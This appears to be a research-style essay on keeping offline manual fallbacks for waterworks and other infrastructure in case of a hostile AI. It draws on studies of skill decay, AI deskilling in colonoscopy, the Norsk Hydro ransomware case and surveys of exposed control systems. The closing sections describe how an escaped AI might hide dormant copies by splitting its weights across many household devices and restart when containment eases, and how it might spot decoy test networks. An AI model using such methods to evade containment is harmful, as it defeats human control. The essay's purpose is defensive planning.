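In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped practising. After more than a year, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would do worse than 92% of people who had just finished training. Physical tasks held up better than mental ones. Many people in such experiments had only recently learned the task, so a worker with 20 years' experience would probably lose less.

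Airline pilots show a similar pattern. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation in stages. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

A waterworks crew might remember how to turn the valves but fail to notice that a gauge is wrong. A drill in which everyone knows the gauges are correct would miss the weakness that matters most if an intruder has tampered with them.

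Emergency skills can fade within months. Reviews of advanced resuscitation training have found that health workers' skills decline within six months to a year, sooner than their knowledge does.

The interval between drills therefore makes a large difference. Suppose everybody can start the pumps unaided just after a drill, and the share who can then falls exponentially, halving in a year. If an emergency comes at a random moment, an average of 72% will be able to start them with yearly drills and 92% with quarterly ones. The rate is invented, and repeated practice usually slows forgetting, so a crew that has drilled for years should do better.

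### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the study could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its arrival and the three months after.

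The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

Other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń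 and colleagues add that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could be partly chance.

The simplest explanation doesn't easily account for another of their results. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% before it arrived. They may have become less attentive even with help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons not reflected in their age and sex.

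Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of the six got worse and three got better. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but their results afterwards were not clearly different from those before it.

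Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may occur only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and disappear once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) casts some doubt on that. A Japanese centre put AI in half its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. But doctors may have improved in other ways over that time, which could have hidden a loss. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study.

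Doctors who keep doing the procedure therefore seem unlikely to suffer a rapid and lasting loss of skill. But these doctors still held the instrument and examined every patient. The operator of an automatic waterworks may do nothing by hand for years, so the general research on unused skills is a better guide to what that operator would lose.

### How Norsk Hydro worked on paper

On 19 March 2019, ransomware struck Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees in 40 countries. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) traces the break-in to an infected email that an employee had opened three months earlier. The company shut down its network, refused to pay the ransom and had its staff go back to working with pen and paper.

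Some plants coped with the cyberattack much better than others. BusinessLIVE's *Aluminium producer Norsk Hydro shuts several plants after cyberattack* (2019) reports that Hydro kept its giant smelters in countries including Norway, Qatar and Brazil running manually on the first day, but shut several extrusion plants, which press aluminium into shaped parts for carmakers and builders. Two days later, the extrusion business was at 50% of capacity, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

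A week after the attack, most of that business had recovered well, but Hydro said its Building Systems unit was still almost at a standstill. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* and *Update on cyber attack April 1* show how the gap between that unit and the rest of the business narrowed.

| Date | Other extrusion and tubing units | Building Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 70–80% of normal output | Almost none |
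| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 1 April | 85% | About 60% |

By then the company's four other business areas were producing normally, though two of them needed more manual work than usual. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12*, published more than three weeks after the attack, reported that the extrusion business still depended on many workarounds and that the company had fallen behind with its billing and accounts.

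Hydro put the total cost at about 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time, more than the $71 million Briggs gives. The extrusion business sold 333,000 tonnes in the first quarter, down from 362,000 a year earlier, according to Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019). Hydro had already planned for the business to sell somewhat less, so the attack caused only part of the fall.

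Briggs reports that retired employees who remembered the old paper system volunteered to come back. Some other sites already had printed records. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a Belgian sales manager who happened to print the whole order book hours before anyone noticed the attack. A team in Hamburg had printed a list of 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of its emergency plan. British staff drew plans with pencils and rulers and sent them by fax.

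The smelters may have done better than Building Systems because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while a supplier of tailored parts has to know what each customer ordered. A waterworks is more like a smelter, but a hospital is more like Building Systems because each patient needs different treatment. The deaths during ransomware attacks are consistent with that comparison.

Running by hand at Hydro was also easier than running a plant with no trustworthy computers. Moody's *LockerGoga cyberattack on Norsk Hydro* points out that the company's industrial control systems were outside the part of the network that the attackers had captured. Many machines therefore probably still had working controllers. The Danish plants bought 25 new PCs and a server, and British customers could send orders by WhatsApp. If an AI had taken over the networks, a company might not be able to do either.

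Something similar happened to the Japanese brewer Asahi on 29 September 2025, when ransomware disabled its systems for orders and shipments in Japan. Staff took orders by hand, telephone and fax. All six of its Japanese breweries were working again by 2 October, but distribution took longer to recover. Electronic ordering did not return until December, and the company expected deliveries to be back to normal only in February 2026. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, hit by a cyberattack a month before Asahi, stopped its factories for more than a month.

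### Keeping the skill alive

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. A simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so crews should also practise working out what is wrong. In a reserve against AI, the simulator would also have to stay off the network, since a tampered one could train a crew to do the wrong thing.

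Research on forgetting and the aviation study give regular practice the best evidence of these proposals, though no trial seems to have compared waterworks that schedule manual days with those that don't. Manual running can also go wrong, so a sensible utility would start with one pump, leave the automatic alarms and safety cut-offs on, and practise chemical dosing only with someone experienced standing by.

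*The AI Resilience Gap* proposes three conditions for a human fallback. It must have staff, the staff must still be able to work without the AI, and they must practise using the fallback often enough to keep it usable. For example, a company might let AI answer customers' questions but keep a call centre in case the AI fails. The company will be tempted to shrink the call centre every year that nothing goes wrong, until the centre can no longer handle the calls. The paper bases its argument on British financial regulation and reports no test of its conditions. Hydro's experience supports the first two, since the retired workers were available and competent.

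A stricter proposal would make operators prove that people can do the work before AI takes over routine control. A plant might have to run for 72 hours without AI while inspectors recorded how long the crew took to gain control, how many mistakes they made and how many staff took part. The plant would publish the result, though preferably not the weaknesses the test revealed.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for this kind of testing. American reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. That makes the proposal seem feasible, but nobody has shown that a public test would preserve manual skills in plants run by AI. A plant could train one excellent crew for the test and neglect the others, so inspectors should choose which shift to test. They should also repeat the test, because a pass from five years ago is weak evidence of current skill.

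Retired operators could form a reserve corps. Hydro's volunteers are an encouraging example, but they were useful only because they remembered a system that the company could still use. If a waterworks stopped manual operation in 2010, an operator who was 50 then is 66 now and will be 75 in 2035. The corps would slowly disappear unless its members taught younger people, which may be the best use of their skills. It would also need to be organised in advance. When Britain asked former doctors and nurses to return in spring 2020, tens of thousands offered, but hospitals put only a minority of them to work.

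### What would one plant have to spend?

Suppose the waterworks for a town of 100,000 needs five people on duty to run by hand: one to coordinate, one for the pumps, one for treatment and two to drive around checking tanks and valves. If each post takes four people, as at the substations, the waterworks needs 20 in total. If it normally employs 12 operators, the other eight could come from the town's other departments and the reserve corps.

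Each person might do four drills of four hours a year and one 12-hour shift of manual running, or 28 hours in all. With 100 hours for planning and instruction, the total is:

(20 × 28) + 100 = 660 hours

At $50 an hour, that costs $33,000 a year, or 33 cents per resident. The time adds up to a little over a third of one full-time job. These figures are guesses. A small village would pay far more per resident because it needs nearly as many posts. Overtime to cover the trainees' ordinary work could double the cost.

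Nuclear operators train much more, commonly for about one week in six. At that rate, the same 20 people would need nearly 7,000 hours a year, or almost four full-time jobs. Few towns would pay for that much training at a waterworks, but it might be reasonable for the small crews who would have to restart a regional grid.

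## How do isolated systems become connected again?

A trained crew can run a waterworks without a network, but the waterworks stays isolated only until someone connects it. In ordinary years, people have many good reasons to do so.

### Why people reconnect isolated plants

Suppose a pump house is 40 minutes' drive from the depot and needs 100 small adjustments a year. At $50 an hour, driving there and back costs about $6,700 a year, while a cellular modem for making the adjustments from a desk might cost a few hundred dollars. The manager sees the saving every year but may not notice the added risk until an attack. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that a mobile connection may be the best or only option at unstaffed sites such as pump houses and substations.

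Maintenance contracts add to the pressure to reconnect. In 2020 the US National Security Agency and CISA warned that internet links to operational technology were multiplying as companies ran more of it remotely and hired outside firms to maintain it, according to SC Magazine's *Government warns OT assets still in danger of attack via internet*. A supplier may need remote access to fix a fault within a promised two hours, so a utility that cuts the link may have to pay more or accept slower repairs. In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, half of all incidents began with unauthorised access from outside. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* adds that the intruders often came in through another company's remote maintenance.

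A plant also has to report to other organisations. The grid's dispatcher needs to know how much power a station is generating, and a regulator may want regular readings of water quality. An automatic link is cheaper than having staff telephone the figures in.

Replacing a worn-out controller can connect an isolated system unintentionally. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a survey for the security company Bitsight, describes modern controllers that have built-in web servers and can send data directly to a cloud service. During the attacks on American waterworks in July 2026, CISA (2026) warned that operators, suppliers and installers had fitted cellular modems that might not appear in any records. *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (Food Manufacturing, 2026) reports that CISA later said the attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems, commonly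 through a controller wired directly to such a modem.

Meanwhile, plants lose their analog fallbacks. A float switch that nobody has used for ten years looks like clutter, but once it is removed, the plant can't run without its computer, even though no new connection has been made. SBA Research's *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a set of slides by the Austrian security researcher Philipp Reisinger, observes that owners scrap analog fallbacks or let them rot, and that suppliers stop selling the equipment and its spare parts. Reisinger argues that keeping these fallbacks will never again be as cheap as it is now. He gives no figures, but his claim is plausible for any part that is about to go out of production.

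### How common are hidden links?

In May 2011 Seán McGurk, who directed a cybersecurity centre at the Department of Homeland Security, told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his department had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. The assessors found an average of 11 direct connections between the two networks, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

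After leaving the government, McGurk said he had conducted more than 500 assessments around the world. In every one, somebody wrongly assured him that there was no connection, according to FedScoop's *Industrial control systems at high risk*. Some links were as ordinary as a printer that both networks shared to save time and money.

These figures are old, and the American companies had volunteered, so they may not have been typical. But later assessments are consistent with them. In 2016 ICS-CERT, the department's team for industrial systems, carried out 130 assessments and found that weak network boundaries were the most common problem for the third year in a row. SecurityWeek reported that they were again the most common problem in a later round of 137 reviews. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) said that 81% of the company's assessments had found poor separation between office and control networks.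 Dragos sells protection against this problem, and its clients aren't a random sample either.

Internet surveys count only the addresses that respond as industrial equipment when scanned over the internet. Censys found about 134,000 such hosts in early 2026, roughly 4% more than in 2024. Bitsight counts the different addresses that respond in a month. Its total rose from 160,000 to 180,000 during 2024, according to TechRadar's *'Unforgivable Exposure'*, but Umbelino reports that it then levelled off at around 170,000 for most of 2025. Those figures cover 13 industrial protocols, the languages the equipment uses to communicate. Including two more protocols brings the 2025 count to about 180,000.

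The surveys can overcount devices. Many industrial devices change address often, so Bitsight may count the same one twice in a month. Some of the systems counted are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. *Rouxii* (2026) cites a census of about 150,000 exposed systems in which roughly one in five was a honeypot or otherwise anomalous. If that share applied to Censys's count, about 107,000 real systems would remain. Bitsight filters out the honeypots it recognises, but *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) points out that scanners can also misclassify real devices as honeypots.

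Nobody knows how many industrial devices exist, so the surveys can't show what share is exposed. They also miss any control network that is connected only to an office network. McGurk's assessments are old, but for these reasons they are more relevant to a planner who wants to know whether a reserve would stay isolated.

There is some evidence that owners can reverse the trend. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) followed four kinds of equipment that had interested Iranian hackers. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number exposed fell for all four, by between 2.8% and 30.9%. But about 70% of the exposed systems in Censys's global count are on consumer and mobile networks. Public records for these networks often name the telephone company instead of the system's owner, so a researcher who finds an exposed system may have no way to warn its owner.

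### One unrecorded link in 20 years

Suppose a reserve site has a 5% chance each year of gaining a link that nobody records. The chance that it gains at least one in 20 years is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

The 5% figure is invented and probably too low for a working plant. A plant that collected McGurk's average of 11 links over 20 years would gain one about every 22 months. The rate for a locked store of spare generators might be below 5%.

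Yearly inspections would help a great deal, provided inspectors don't keep missing the same links.

| Inspection | Chance of a link just before the 20th inspection | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| Each link has an 80% chance of discovery every year | 6% | 1% |
| Inspectors always find four-fifths of links and never find the rest | 21% | 18% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because inspectors who never open a panel will miss the modem behind it every year. Changing the inspectors or their methods from time to time would bring the result closer to the row above. If each of 1,100 districts had one such site, about 700 sites would have a link after 20 years without inspections. If yearly inspections had an 80% chance of finding a link, about 40 sites would have one at any given time.

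Even good inspections leave a 64% chance that the site was connected at some point, and an intruder may need only one opportunity. A crew that finds a modem should therefore unplug it and also reload the controllers from a clean copy.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking the routing tables, which tell network equipment where to send data, and regularly testing whether the vital and ordinary networks can reach each other. These checks could miss a modem wired to a single controller, so somebody also has to open the cabinets, follow every cable to its end and look for aerials. Checking the telephone bills for unexplained SIM cards takes little effort, but the bills won't show any that a supplier pays for.

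### What a closed plant misses

The Directorate lists missed security updates, infected memory sticks and reduced visibility from outside among the risks of isolation. Staff can first scan each stick on a separate computer, a practice called sheep dipping, but that computer may also be missing updates.

When outsiders can see less of what happens in a plant, more depends on its crew. Dragos reports that 30% of the incidents it investigated began with odd behaviour that the plant's owner couldn't explain, while 82% of organisations had no clear rule for when such behaviour should lead to a cyber investigation. A closed plant needs such a rule in writing, since nobody other than the crew is likely to raise the alarm.

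Missing updates is less serious than it sounds, partly because many flaws have no update. Bitsight's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting*, citing CISA, reports that almost 30% have none. Security Affairs' *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* (2026) describes a flaw in waterworks controllers rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Attackers were already using it and there was no patch, so isolating the controllers took the place of patching them. Dragos judged that only 3% of the flaws reported in 2025 needed immediate action.

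An update can also bring in the infection it is meant to prevent. Suppose each delivery of software to a closed plant has a 0.5% chance of carrying something malicious. Over 20 years, monthly deliveries would give a 70% chance of at least one infection, and yearly deliveries about 10%. The 0.5% is a guess, but the risk grows with the number of deliveries, so a closed plant should probably update rarely and try each update on a spare controller first.

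An isolated system can't avoid updates altogether. Umbelino warns that computers that store the time in a common 32-bit format will run out of numbers on 19 January 2038, and that a widely used time signal has a similar problem in February 2036. Industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, so some controllers bought today will still be running then. A crew can look for the fault now by setting a spare controller's clock forward.

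Updates also matter much more if the plant is going to reconnect. A controller that has been isolated for ten years may have known flaws that were never fixed, so the crew should install the missing updates or replace the controller before reconnecting it.

### One-way links and software-free limits

A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction, so a closed plant can use one to keep reporting. In a common design, a light source on the plant's side sends data down an optical fibre to a detector on the other side, and no fibre runs back. The waterworks could send water-quality readings to the regulator and vibration readings to the pump's manufacturer, and nobody could send a command back through the diode.

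The Directorate says that diodes may let some data flow during a long isolation, but it tells operators to get expert help because a badly installed diode can disrupt the plant. Much ordinary software exchanges messages with the receiver before it sends data, a step called a handshake. A diode blocks the receiver's replies, so engineers have to install software that sends without waiting for them.

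An outward data diode, which lets data leave a plant but not enter it, allows the plant to report readings without a two-way link, but the plant still needs updates. A diode facing inward could deliver them, but it would let in malware just as easily. An outward diode also can't give a supplier remote control, so the supplier would have to telephone a worker at the pump. A hostile AI that intercepted the readings would learn how well the plant was running.

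Controls without software have nothing to update, so operators don't have to choose between updating them and keeping them isolated. Reisinger's examples include relief valves and a spring-loaded weight that, much like a turbine's governor, trips a valve before a machine spins fast enough to destroy itself. Such devices enforce a single limit well, such as a maximum speed or pressure. They are less suited to complicated work like adjusting several chemical doses together, so a large treatment plant would probably still need some computers.

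As a compromise, some controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to the program until a person on site turns it. This works only if the person turns it back afterward. In 2017 attackers tampered with safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant where the key had stayed in the programming position.

### Dormant copies after a crisis

Reconnecting isolated systems after a loss of control would be far more dangerous than in an ordinary year. It could reactivate the dormant copies of the AI that Gruetzemacher warns about, and the threat could return at nearly its original strength.

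Gruetzemacher gives an example of how an AI might prepare to return once governments relax containment. Before it is contained, the AI splits its weights (the numbers that make up the model) among many household devices and leaves behind a small program with the passwords to them. The program monitors the news and other communications for signs that governments are relaxing containment. It then issues a prompt that the AI wrote in advance, which restarts the AI across the devices. The restarted AI can use the lessons of its failed attempt.

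Cleaning most of the devices might not be enough. Suppose the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the AI uses an error-correcting code to store it in one-gigabyte pieces, so that any 1,000 pieces are enough to rebuild it. If the AI put one piece on each of 10,000 devices, defenders would have to clean more than 9,000 of them. If it used a million devices, they would have to clean more than 999,000.

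Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI running this way might need excessive computation and suffer long delays. It would be much more dangerous in a data centre, so guarding data centres may do more good than hunting for every piece of it. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a safe mode, which would allow checks before normal work resumes. Vermeer raises the possibility of a hunter AI that searches for the rogue one and destroys it. But the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, and people would have to trust the hunter.

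Governments could instead restore the power but keep the networks and people's own devices off indefinitely. The AI would probably stay hidden, however, and after a quiet year the temptation to reconnect would be strong. Replacing all the equipment, the extreme option, could give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

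Even replacing infected computers might not work, because factories need computers to make new ones. If the AI had altered a factory's design files or test software, the replacements could be infected too.

### How a reserve could help without catching the infection

A reserve could supply controllers bought before the AI existed, clean copies of the controllers' programs, printed drawings and electricity, all of which the rebuilders would otherwise lack. A waterworks could replace one of its controllers with one from the reserve and check the new controller's readings against those of mechanical gauges for several weeks. It could then use new cables and switches to link that controller to others that had passed the same test. The old network would stay separate until nobody needed anything on it.

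The reserve should follow a one-way rule like the data diode's, with equipment going out and nothing that contains software coming back. A workshop can accept a paper order for 12 shafts, each 40 mm across, without letting in software. A machinist still has to check that the dimensions make sense, since an AI could have altered the drawing. The reserve should also keep some of its sites off the new network for years, so people can start again if the first attempt fails.

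Defenders might try to expose a dormant copy of an AI by putting suspect computers on a sealed test network and feeding them fake news that the world had reconnected. But the copy might recognise the trick. *Rouxii* cites researchers who distinguished decoy industrial controllers from real ones by the timing of their replies alone. So if no copy responded, that would be only weak evidence that the computers were clean.

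### Who should decide that reconnection is safe?

Waiting to reconnect also causes deaths. Suppose each week without networks kills 1,000 people, and the AI's return would kill 10 million. Counting only lives, another week of checks is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a return by more than 1 in 10,000. If a reserve cut weekly deaths to 100, that threshold would fall to 1 in 100,000. Nobody could measure probabilities that small, but the comparison shows how a reserve could give people more time to check.

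Gruetzemacher proposes that restarting large power systems after a shutdown should require two people with physical credentials. This would make an unauthorised restart harder, but somebody would still have to decide when they should act. A company losing money every day will want to reconnect early, while a security agency that expects to be blamed for a second disaster may wait too long.

The decision to reconnect should probably be divided among several groups, because a body that decided who could use a network would have a great deal of power. Gruetzemacher warns that a recovery that concentrates power or closes off future choices would be inadequate. A national panel that included engineers, doctors and people from outside government could set the tests in advance and publish the results. The legislature could vote at fixed intervals on whether to keep the networks off. The people in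 charge of each reserve site could refuse to reconnect it, which would also protect the site against a forged national order.

Countries would also have to decide when to connect their networks to one another. A government could check every machine at home and still let the AI back in by linking to a neighbour that had checked less carefully. The two countries could trade goods and talk by radio for years before they joined their networks.
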